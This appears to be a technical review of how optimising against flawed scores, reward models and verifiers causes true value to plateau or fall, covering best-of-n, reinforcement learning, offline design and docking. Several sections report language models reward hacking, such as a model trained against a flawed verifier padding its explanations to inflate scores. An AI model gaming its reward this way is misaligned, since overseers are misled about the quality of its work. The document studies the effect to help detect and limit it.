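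Most variants of a fluorescent protein with a single mutation still glow brightly. *Hyena architecture enables fast and efficient protein language modeling* explains that further mutations can interact and destroy the fluorescence, or sometimes restore it. Suppose two mutations each make the protein slightly brighter, but together they stop it glowing. A score fitted to each mutation separately may add the two gains. A search for high scores will then favour the combination, because each mutation raises the score.

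Liu and colleagues used the 2016 measurements for the GFP search described earlier. As the search moved away from the training data, the score rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. They did not retrain the score during the search. Someone who saw only the scores would have thought the search was making steady progress.

Liu and colleagues describe this example in one paragraph and a chart, without stating the units, search method or number of runs. The example therefore shows that the failure happens on real measurements, but not how large it usually is. They use it to argue for updating the score during the search, as their system *Janus* does.

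Keeping the search within the range of the training data would prevent this failure, but it could also rule out the best designs. *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which each design is described by a single number. The training data run from −1.5 to 1.5, and the search proposes designs between 1.55 and 3. Designs near 1.85 are good, while those near 2.58 are poor but have inflated scores. A search confined to the training range would miss both groups. According to *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026), this is the central difficulty of the field, since the data may hardly cover the region with the best designs.

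### Following the slope of a flawed score

Gradient search calculates which small change raises the score fastest, so it doesn't depend on finding an improvement by chance. Suppose a design has 10,000 adjustable numbers that don't affect its true value, but changing any one of them by 1 moves the score up or down by 0.001. Changing them all by 1 in random directions typically moves the score by about 0.1, because most of the errors cancel. Gradient search changes each number in the direction that raises the score, so the same size of change raises it by 10. Testing the score on randomly altered designs would therefore give little warning of how large the error can become.

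Researchers have studied this problem for years in offline model-based optimisation, which designs new candidates from a fixed set of past measurements. In older work, Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching*, compared two gradient searches that start from the same design. One follows the slope of the score S, and the other follows the slope of the true value V, which a real search could not do. After m steps of size λ, the true values of the two results differ by at most

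$$m\lambda\ell\,(1+\lambda\mu)^{m-1}\,\max_x \|\nabla V(x)-\nabla S(x)\|,$$

where ℓ limits how steep V can be and μ limits how quickly its slope can change. More steps or larger steps allow a bigger difference. Very few tiny steps keep the difference small, but then the search hardly improves on its starting design.

The last factor is the largest error in the score's slope, which can be large even when the score's values are accurate. For example, $S(x) = V(x) + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope is off by as much as 10. Training a score to predict values therefore doesn't guarantee that a gradient search will move in a useful direction. However, the formula is an upper limit, and a search may do much better if it never reaches the points where the slope error is largest.

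Later work describes the same failure. *ROOT* (2025) says that learned scores often predict erratically for designs unlike their training data. In the 2025 blog post *reflecting on past work*, Beckham, a former researcher in the field, writes that a common baseline, which starts from training designs and climbs the score's gradient, raises the predicted reward but tends to produce designs that are poor by the real measure. The highest-scoring designs are often physically implausible. Yet *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) reports that this baseline was still the most common approach in 2026.

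### The same flaws under different kinds of search

A language-model system can get higher scores by retraining the model's weights, selecting among its outputs or rewriting its prompt. Wahi compares these three methods using an imaginary model with only five possible outputs, so that every average can be calculated exactly.

| Output | Starting probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
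| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Both proxies score the best output, c, almost correctly. Proxy A greatly overrates d and e, which the model rarely produces. Proxy B greatly overrates a, which is worthless and makes up half of the model's outputs. Before optimisation, the average true value of the model's outputs is 0.3085.

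To represent retraining, Wahi uses a flexible method that can give the outputs any probabilities. Starting from probabilities $p_0$, it sets

$$q_\lambda(i) \propto p_0(i)\,e^{\lambda S(i)},$$

with λ rising from 0 to 20. This is the exact solution of the reinforcement-learning objective given earlier, with a KL penalty of strength 1/λ. Selection is best-of-n, with up to 4,096 drafts.

The stand-in for prompting is much more limited. It assigns the five outputs the fixed numbers −1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2. A prompt multiplies each output's probability by $e^{tf}$, where f is the output's number and t lies between −2 and 2, and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. A prompt can therefore only shift the outputs towards the a end or the e end of the list, and the range of t limits how far. Wahi doesn't claim that real prompts work like this.

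With proxy A, flexible optimisation at first raises the average true value, which peaks near 0.666 when λ is about 6 and c makes up 55% of the outputs. By λ = 20, d and e together make up 80% of the outputs, and the average has fallen to 0.398. Best-of-n peaks at about 0.680 with eight drafts but falls to 0.29 with 100, which is worse than not searching. The bounded prompt ends at 0.603, the best final result of the three.

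With proxy B, the prompt shifts the outputs the other way until 92% of the outputs are a, and the average true value drops to about 0.042. The table shows the results for each method at its strongest setting, calculated from Wahi's inputs.

| Method | Proxy A: score | Proxy A: true value | Proxy B: score | Proxy B: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.751 | 0.309 |
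| Flexible optimisation | 0.923 | 0.398 | 0.895 | 0.095 |
| Best of 4,096 drafts | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.000 |
| Bounded prompt | 0.792 | 0.603 | 0.870 | 0.042 |

Best-of-n did best with proxy A but worse than flexible optimisation with proxy B, because the overrated output was rare at the start with proxy A and common with proxy B. Best-of-n can multiply an output's probability by at most n. With eight drafts, e can therefore rise from 0.5% to no more than 4%, while a rises from 50% to 99.6%.

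A KL limit has a similar weakness. If an output has starting probability p, making the model produce only that output takes a divergence of ln(1/p), which is 0.69 for a and 5.3 for e. If developers cap the divergence at 0.7, the model can still switch entirely to a, but it can't produce e more than about 23% of the time. As long as the limit holds, it therefore protects the search from errors far from its starting point. If the prompt's limit were 4 instead of 2, its result with proxy A would fall from 0.603 to 0.398. But a limit that leaves room for useful improvement offers little protection from a large error on outputs that are already common.

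How far a search moves the distribution is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. Under proxy A, the bounded prompt produces a KL divergence of 1.22 and nearly doubles the average true value, while under proxy B it produces a divergence of only 0.44 and the average falls by 86%. Distance does limit how much the average overstatement can increase. Wahi derives that if the score's errors span a range of width M, a divergence of d can increase it by at most $M\sqrt{d/2}$. This limit doesn't include overstatement that existed before the search, which already averaged 0.44 under proxy B.

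Real systems often combine these methods, so errors can pass from one to the next. Wahi describes how a new prompt can make a flawed output more common, best-of-n can select it, and training on the selected outputs can build it into the weights. Limiting only the last stage would be too late, because the earlier stages have already changed the training data.

### What an exploit requires

A search can exploit a score's errors only if some candidates score higher than others that are truly better, and the search can reach those overrated candidates. If the program in the first example could not write answers longer than 300 words, the score's error on longer answers would do no harm.

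Finally, for a search that moves in small steps, the score has to rise along the path to the overrated region. Suppose the score is very low for answers between 300 and 700 words but too high for longer ones. A search that starts with a shorter answer and changes its length by at most 50 words at a time would stop at 300, because the next step would lower the score. Best-of-n doesn't need those steps, so it would select an 800-word draft if the model happened to write one. Whether an error is dangerous therefore depends on the search as well as the score.

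### Training against verifiers with known flaws

In most experiments with language models, nobody knows the true value of every output. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate it. An automated gatekeeper applies written rules to features like the user's role and the type of data to decide whether to allow or block an AI agent's action, such as sending an email. A small language model then explains the decision in two to four sentences.

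There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can check what the gatekeeper would do for each one. For each decision, it lists every minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, but would not if any feature were removed from the set. The program is an exact process oracle because it checks the reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself.

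The true reward depends mainly on two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal reason. Recall, R, is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation cites, using whichever reason it matches best. The reward combines them as

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

with deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. An explanation that cites eight features when only three matter has a precision of 0.375 and a recall of 1, which gives a reward of 0.55.

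Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven kinds of verifier, each with one specific fault, and used them to supply the training rewards. The verifier served as the score, while the exact oracle measured the true value of every output without affecting the training. The 4-billion-parameter model started with a true reward of 0.731 on 96 test cases, and each run had 150 steps. The table also gives the share of test pairs in which the verifier scored the worse explanation higher, counting ties as half.

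| Verifier | Fault | Pairs misranked | Final true reward | Steps without a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall-only | Ignores precision | 19% | 0.692 | 75 |
| Outcome-only | Checks only the stated decision | 45% | 0.714 | 137 |
| Noisy, 5% | Misreads each feature as cited or uncited 5% of the time | 8% | 0.821 | 0 |
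| Noisy, 15% | The same, 15% of the time | 19% | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| Noisy, 30% | The same, 30% of the time | 35% | 0.641 | 0 |
| Coarse | Can't tell some related features apart | 4% | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Stale | Uses a rulebook with one rule missing | 7% | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Language-model judge | Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 9% | 0.865 | 26 |

Two numbers in a cell come from two runs.

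The sufficiency verifier met all the conditions for an exploit. Citing extra features can never make a set of reasons insufficient, so the verifier scores padded explanations too highly, and the model can easily write them. In the first run, the verifier's average score on the test cases reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 during training in that run, and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. Arunkumar and colleagues had predicted this increase before the runs.

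One late explanation said that a rule had blocked an intern's email because of the intern's role, missing authentication, read-only access, personal data, credentials, a public web address and earlier violations. Five of the eight features it cited were irrelevant. The explanation scored a perfect 1.00 but had a true reward of 0.55. The average word count of the explanations fell, so a check on length would have missed the problem. The recall-only verifier led to the same behaviour, with a final score of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692.

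The outcome-only verifier misranked far more pairs than the sufficiency verifier, but the model could learn almost nothing from it. At each step, training compares eight explanations of the same case and favours those that score above the group's average. Nearly all explanations stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps all eight got the same perfect score and none was favoured. The true reward ended at 0.714, close to where it started. Poor explanations did get scores that were far too high, but better ones scored just as high, so training didn't push the model towards the poor ones.

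When the verifier misread features at random with an error rate of 5%, the model still improved, to 0.821. At 15%, the verifier misread at least one feature in about 80% of explanations. These errors did about as much damage as padding, though the model didn't start padding. Training at 15% and 30% left the model worse than when it started, but the verifier's scores ended even lower than the true reward, which makes the failure easier to notice.

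Training with the stale and coarse verifiers and the language-model judge produced models about as good as exact training did, although one coarse run was slightly worse than expected. These verifiers often gave wrong values but mostly ranked explanations correctly. In one run, the stale verifier's average score ended at only 0.46, although the true reward reached 0.840. The judge initially gave explanations 0.884 when they were worth 0.731, so Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected the model to exploit it. The model did not, as the small share of misranked pairs had suggested.

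In a formula fitted to these runs, damage is proportional to the share of misranked pairs multiplied by the share of steps that changed the model, and it grows 2.3 times as fast for verifiers that overrate explanations as for those that underrate them. That difference depends on the adjustment for steps. The recall-only and 15% noise verifiers misranked the same share of pairs and had similar final losses relative to exact training (0.18 for recall-only, 0.19 and 0.22 for 15% noise), but the recall-only verifier did its damage in half as many steps that changed the model.

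The padding result held up in further tests, but the effect was smaller. Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training software and repeated the sufficiency experiment in ten setups, using two base models. The flawed verifier reduced the true reward in all ten, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. The smallest loss came from a model with little preliminary training. When the same model had more preliminary training, its loss rose to 0.087, which suggests that a model needs a certain level of skill before it can reach the exploit.

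These results come from one narrow task and models of about 4 billion parameters, and most of the verifiers were hand-written programs with deliberate faults. A trained reward model's errors are harder to list in advance. Even the exact reward proved flawed when Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on five real access policies. The model trained to pad still cited nearly everything, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of only 0.702. Yet its combined $F_1$ of 0.779 was the highest of the six models compared, although the differences were within the margin of error.

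## How true value changes as search pressure grows

Arunkumar and colleagues trained each model for 150 steps, so their results mainly compare verifiers at one level of effort. True value often rises when a search begins to use a flawed score and falls only later. The size of the gain and the point where true value starts to fall both depend on how strongly the search optimises the score.

### Two measures of pressure

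In best-of-n, the obvious measure is n, the number of drafts compared. Reinforcement learning has no such number, so researchers usually use the KL divergence from the penalty described earlier. For a trained model π and a starting model π_ref, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

The divergence is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's outputs. If a model stops giving the worse half of its answers, each remaining answer becomes twice as probable, and the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69.

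Best-of-n has a KL divergence too, and it depends only on n. Let u be the share of the model's possible answers that score below a given answer. A single random draft is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. The best of n drafts falls below u only if all n do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

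The formula assumes that no two answers tie, but ties are common in Wahi's imaginary model with five outputs. With 4,096 drafts, the formula gives a divergence of 7.3, but the actual divergence is 5.3.

Gao and colleagues work with d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so d grows in proportion to the change. For example, shifting a normal distribution by δ standard deviations gives a KL divergence of δ²/2, so d is δ/√2.

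### The 2022 experiment

Measuring how true value changes as search pressure grows would have taken a very large number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human judges and treated its score as the true value. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxies on those labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score, which the search never used.

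The gold score rose and then fell under both kinds of search. Writing R for the gain over the starting model, they fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

In the best-of-n formula, α sets how fast the gain grows at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The formula was chosen using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

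If β were zero, the gain would rise with d forever. The earlier example with normally distributed true values and errors comes close to this, since the champion's expected true value stays between 0.92 and 0.96 times d for pools of ten to a million candidates.

A positive β gives a peak at d = α/(2β). The table shows an invented case with α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Drafts | KL divergence | d | Gain in true value |
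|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

The first ten drafts bring 72% of the largest possible gain, and the first hundred bring 94%. Continuing to 60,000 loses only 7% of the peak, so the main drawback of searching too hard here is the computing time. But the result is very sensitive to β. With β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 12 drafts and is back to zero by 1,400.

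The best-of-n formula also gives losses that grow without limit, which can't be right if answers can only be so bad. So it describes the range that Gao and colleagues measured but is a poor guide far beyond it.

The reinforcement-learning formula peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With α = 1, halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from about 2.7 to about 20, whereas halving β in the best-of-n formula doubles the peak distance. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues say it probably doesn't hold near there.

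Later evidence supports the general shape better than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It measured true value by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fit about as well.

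### What moved the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised harder before the gold score fell. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the gold score substantially, whereas training on the same comparisons four times did not change it.

The size of the language model mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because its answers were better to begin with, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve, without raising the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

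"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-n to get the same improvement. Best-of-n can only pick from what the starting model writes, and its divergence grows with ln n. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the last, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that change may have nothing to do with the score. A model that switched from American to British spelling would have a higher KL divergence even if neither the proxy nor the gold score changed. KL divergence is therefore useful for comparing two runs of the same method, but it's a poor way to compare search pressure between methods.

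Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which the search leaves the range of answers the proxy learned from. This is their interpretation of the curves, which they didn't test separately. Their set-up also doesn't capture any difference between the gold model and real people. Since the proxies and the gold model were networks of the same kind, they may have shared mistakes that people would not make.

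### Labels as a ceiling

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of labelled data changes the curve. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the achievable gain grows roughly like $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$, where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL budget.

Their mathematical model gives every answer an independent, normally distributed true value with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of all answers relevant. They prove that

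$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit depends on K because shifting a distribution by a divergence of K can't raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which matches the early growth that Gao and colleagues saw. It depends on M because M comparisons label at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of those are relevant to a given prompt. The labels give no information about the remaining answers, so the search can do no better than find the best of the labelled ones.

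Suppose σ is 1 and 1% of answers are relevant to each prompt. With 10,000 comparisons, the gain can't exceed 3.26, and raising the KL budget above 5.3 brings no further benefit. Using a hundred times as many comparisons, a million, raises the limit by only 37%, to 4.45.

The theory predicts that true value levels off as search pressure grows, but it doesn't explain why true value falls. To show that a search can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues build a proxy that scores each answer by its expected true value given all the labels. As with the shrunken scores described earlier, the chosen answer's true value then equals its score on average, so searching harder can't lower its expected true value. This isn't guaranteed for a neural network trained on the same labels.

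Treating answers as independent is also a severe simplification. A real reward model might learn from one comparison that a wrong date makes an answer worse, and apply that to thousands of unlabelled answers. The share p is only a crude substitute for this generalisation, so the numerical ceiling is not a literal estimate for real systems.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, then used each to select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They recorded the highest average gold score reached at any number of answers, n. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted these peak scores with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.571 for a straight line in M.

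However, a curve in ln M reached 0.990. When random noise changed about a third of the labels, ln M fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$ for that proxy. Each curve had only ten points, which is little data for distinguishing two such similar shapes. With the two larger proxies and error-free labels, the evidence favoured $\sqrt{\ln M}$. Under either formula, each further doubling of the labels adds little.

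The 2026 results add a limit from data to the 2022 findings but don't replace the 2022 curves. Aouad and colleagues did not refit α and β, and because they compared the peaks, their fits don't estimate how fast true value falls afterwards. They also imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting a fixed set of answers, and left testing with real training and people's preferences to future work.

### When a fall is unavoidable

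Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, look for conditions that force the rise and fall. They too describe each answer by its rank u under the proxy. Let r(u) be the average true value of answers at rank u. The average true value of the best of n drafts is then

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

Suppose a score ranks answers perfectly except that the top 5% are worthless. True value is equal to u up to a rank of 0.95 and is 0 above it, which gives

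$$f(n) = \frac{n}{n+1}\,0.95^{\,n+1}.$$

A single draft has an average true value of 0.45. Choosing the highest-scoring of four drafts raises the average to 0.62, the peak, but choosing from 50 lowers it to 0.07. The value falls because 5% of drafts are worthless yet outscore all the good ones, so the search selects a worthless draft whenever there is one. The chance of at least one is 19% among four drafts and 92% among 50.

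A small increase in the number of drafts, n, makes answers above rank $e^{-1/n}$ more likely to win and all others less likely. With four drafts, that boundary is at 0.78, so some of the added probability goes to good answers. By 50 drafts it has risen to 0.98, and all of the added probability goes to worthless ones. The boundary keeps rising as n grows, so if true value declines towards the very top of the ranking, more drafts must eventually replace better answers with worse ones.

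A more general theorem by Khalaf and colleagues covers searches with a single adjustable strength, such as n. Increasing the strength must always shift probability from lower-scoring to higher-scoring outputs, and the rate of this shift must increase steadily with rank. Best-of-n meets both conditions. Khalaf and colleagues claim that for such searches, if true value is bounded and never negative, f either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once.

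Search pressure doesn't inevitably do harm with every imperfect proxy. The result they call the inevitability of reward hacking allows true value to follow any of four shapes as search pressure grows: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, or steady decline. Their condition for a rise then a fall is that r slopes upwards at the bottom of the ranking and downwards at the top.

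The theorem is also too broad as Khalaf and colleagues state it. Take

$$r(u) = u - 1.8u^2 + 0.95u^3,$$

which is bounded and never negative. The average true value is 0.1375 with one draft, 0.1467 with two, 0.1399 with ten and 0.1477 with a hundred. It rises, falls and rises again. The proof relies on a result about averages of a fixed function, but the function they apply it to changes with n.

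For best-of-n, the claim holds if we also assume that r(u) has a single peak, because f can then have at most one peak. This assumption may hold for one prompt but fail for a collection of them, since true value may peak at different ranks for different prompts.

The condition at the bottom of the ranking describes what happens as n approaches zero, but a real search starts with one draft, so meeting it does not guarantee that a second draft helps. For example, r(u) = u(1 − u) meets the conditions at both ends, yet the average true value is the same for one draft and two, and falls with further drafts. Going from one draft to two raises the average exactly when true value and rank are positively correlated. If r(u) slopes downwards at the top, f must eventually fall, whatever r does elsewhere.

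Experiments are needed to find out whether true value falls at the highest scores of real proxies. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with 44 million parameters and used them to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. They report runs in which true value rose and then fell as search pressure grew. Their method, HedgeTune, uses the turning point to decide when to stop searching. The proxies were very small, and in the runs shown in the main text, a quarter of the training labels were noisy.

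### Proxies that omit something people value

Philosophers and economists ask a related question about simplified targets, such as test scores for education or GDP for welfare. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. In the model, the world has several features and people want more of each, but the proxy counts only some of them. Increasing any feature uses more of a limited supply of resources, and each feature has a lowest possible level.

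In this model, maximising the proxy drives every feature it omits to its lowest level. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy measures. In Neth's example, a department that rewards only the number of papers ends up publishing variations of the same paper, because significance and originality take time that could go into writing more papers.

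Suppose people value happiness x and beauty y equally, so true value is x + y, and the budget requires $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best state within the budget has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximising a proxy that counts only happiness gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. Starting from x = y = 3, an optimiser can first increase happiness by using the spare budget, which raises true value from 6 to about 6.58. After that it can increase happiness only by reducing beauty, and true value falls to 4.25.

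From x = y = 2, the same search raises true value from 4 to 6 before it drops to a final 4.25. Maximising a proxy can therefore be worse than stopping earlier but still better than doing nothing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for serious harm is that the feasible states above any given level of true value form a closed and bounded set. Under that condition, the harm can be arbitrarily large if the omitted features can fall far enough. Neth objects that the features may not be able to fall that far, as with beauty in the example, which cannot go below zero. Neth also objects that the condition excludes every true utility with a lower limit, although a proxy can clearly do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

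Neth offers two conditions instead. Minimal Balance requires every best feasible state to have at least one feature that the proxy omits above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never reaches a best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. The example satisfies Actual Balance when the search starts at x = y = 3 but not when it starts at x = y = 2.

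The plausibility of Actual Balance depends on where a search begins. It seems reasonable when the search begins with a working hospital or an established research department, which already has many good features that no proxy measures. But random designs have little value to begin with, so almost any useful result of a search that starts from them will be an improvement.

The theorem about omitted features also assumes that every feature competes for the same resources and that the optimiser can reach the state with the highest proxy score. The first assumption fails if well-rested researchers write more papers, because cutting their rest then doesn't raise the proxy score. The second fails when a basketball club picks the tallest of 400 applicants. The club can ignore teamwork without ending up with the least cooperative player, because it can't redesign an applicant to trade teamwork for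 height. Best-of-n has a similar limit, while evolutionary search and reinforcement learning have more freedom to make such trades.

Neth stresses that these results concern the long run and give no rate, so they can't be used to predict whether the trouble starts after ten steps or ten billion. They can still help someone decide whether to use the proxy. In the example, maximising the proxy yields 2.40 less than maximising true value. Finding out and pursuing true value is therefore worthwhile if the effort loses less than 2.40 in value, but if it loses more, the proxy is the better choice even though it misses the best state.

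### More molecules, more potent drugs?

Drug discovery offers some evidence against expecting true value to decline. In docking, a computer tries each molecule in many positions in a protein's pocket and scores how well it should bind. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* (Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas et al., 2026) searched for molecules that bind to a receptor involved in immune and inflammatory responses. One library held about 7 million molecules and another 2.6 billion, about 370 times as many.

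The larger library had about 200 times as many high-scoring molecules, and its scores were better overall. Its best activating molecule bound more than 14 times as tightly as the best molecule from the smaller library. Several of its molecules switched the receptor on or off at nanomolar concentrations, while none from the smaller library measurably affected the receptor's activity.

But Rachman and colleagues tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library, against 290 from the larger one. The hit rate was about one in six for both libraries (6 of 34 and 49 of 290). Ten of the 290 (3.4%) bound at a concentration of 1 micromolar or less, as did at least one of the 34 (2.9%). Testing more molecules gives more chances of finding an exceptional one, so some of the larger library's advantage in potency may come from the extra laboratory tests.

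The two searches also used different shapes of the receptor and different binding tests. A third search, through 1.6 billion molecules, used the same receptor shape and binding test as the small one. It produced 16 confirmed hits from 151 molecules. This 11% rate is lower, but the search tried only a quarter as many positions per molecule, and Rachman and colleagues fully tested only 22 of the 49 promising molecules.

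The researchers also used criteria other than the score to choose molecules. In the largest search, 164 million molecules passed the score threshold. Filters for features such as particular hydrogen bonds cut these to about 75,000. The researchers then grouped similar molecules and chose 327 by eye for synthesis. These extra checks could have removed many overrated molecules. Rachman and colleagues also describe the correlation between docking scores and binding strength as very weak.

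The comparison still counts against a general rule that more search makes things worse, because searching hundreds of times as many molecules produced no clear collapse in the hit rate. But it is weak evidence about learned scores, because docking scores are largely physics-based. They add up estimates of the attraction between atoms, electrical forces and the energy needed to remove a molecule from water. The researchers adjusted some settings using 34 known binders and 1,690 decoys, but the same physical terms apply to a molecule unlike any of these. There is no comparable reason to expect a neural network trained on a few thousand molecules to stay accurate on unfamiliar ones.

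### What separates gain, plateau and decline

More search keeps helping as long as true value still increases with score among the highest-scoring candidates the search can reach. This is the case when the score's errors are independent and normally distributed.

True value plateaus when the score no longer distinguishes between the best candidates. The labels may contain no more information about them, as in Aouad and colleagues' theory, or many candidates may share the same perfect score. Further search then uses computing time but doesn't lower true value.

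True value falls with further search when the highest-scoring candidates are worse than those scoring just below them. Independent heavy-tailed errors can cause this, but they only bring true value back towards the pool average. It falls below that average only if the errors favour bad candidates. For example, padding can raise the score while making the answer worse, or the score can omit a valuable feature that candidates lose as they gain something it counts.

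A random test set is a poor way to find out which case applies. The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates typically comes from the top 0.1% of the ranking, and a random sample of 1,000 true evaluations would include only about one candidate from that range. Testing whether a search of that size still helps requires true evaluations of high-scoring candidates.

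## What a perfect final validator can and cannot do

Many searches evaluate their highest-scoring candidates, but only after the search ends. We can assume that this final test never makes a mistake. Real tests do, but this assumption shows how much damage a poor score can do even when the final test is perfect.

### Why the hit rate limits the result

A final validator tests only the candidates that the search selects. The basketball club gives trials to five of its 400 applicants. A perfect trial shows exactly how good those five are, but nothing about the other 395.

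Testing players also doesn't make them better. If all five would contribute little, the club can reject them all, but the trials can't provide a good player to sign instead.

Finally, the budget limits the number of tests. If it covers m tests, and a share h of the m candidates tested are good, a perfect validator confirms exactly mh good candidates, or none if h is zero. This share, the hit rate, depends on the score and how the search uses it, so a better validator can't raise h. Replacing a validator that misses one good candidate in five with a perfect one increases the number of good candidates found by a quarter, whereas doubling the hit rate doubles that number.

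### A deeper search that finds less

The numbers in this invented example come from simple arithmetic, not from an experiment. In a pool of n candidates, 0.1% are good and 0.5% are bad but overrated. The score ranks all the overrated candidates first, the good ones second and everything else last. A perfect validator then tests the top 100.

| Pool size | Overrated candidates | Good candidates | Good candidates found |
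|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 16,700 | about 83 | about 17 | about 17 |
| 18,000 | 90 | 18 | 10 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 20 | 0 |

In the pool of 2,000, the top 100 includes all ten overrated candidates, the two good ones and 88 ordinary ones. Larger pools contain more good candidates, and the validator finds all of them until the overrated and good candidates together fill the 100 places, at n = 100/0.006, or about 16,700. After that, every extra 1,000 candidates bring five more overrated ones, which push five good ones out of the top 100. From 20,000 candidates on, all 100 tests go to overrated candidates.

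Testing 100 random candidates would find 0.1 good ones on average, whatever the size of the pool. So the score beats random choice by a factor of 100 in a pool of 10,000 but does worse in a pool of 20,000, even though its share of errors is the same in both pools and the validator is perfect in both.

If only 0.01% of candidates are overrated, the peak moves to about 91 finds in a pool of about 91,000, and the finds don't reach zero until the pool has a million candidates. In general, if a share *a* of the pool is overrated and a share *g* is good, the best pool size for *m* tests is *m*/(*a* + *g*), which gives *mg*/(*a* + *g*) finds.

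The table assumes that every pool contains exactly these shares. If the pool is a random draw from a larger population, the fall is less abrupt. A search through 20,000 candidates would still find about four good ones on average, because some pools contain fewer than 100 overrated candidates. By 25,000 candidates, the average is below the 0.1 good candidates that random testing finds.

The result depends more on the assumption that overrated candidates outscore good ones. If the two groups were evenly mixed at the top of the ranking, a sixth of the tests would succeed in any pool of more than 16,700 candidates, and the number of good candidates found would level off at about 17 instead of falling.

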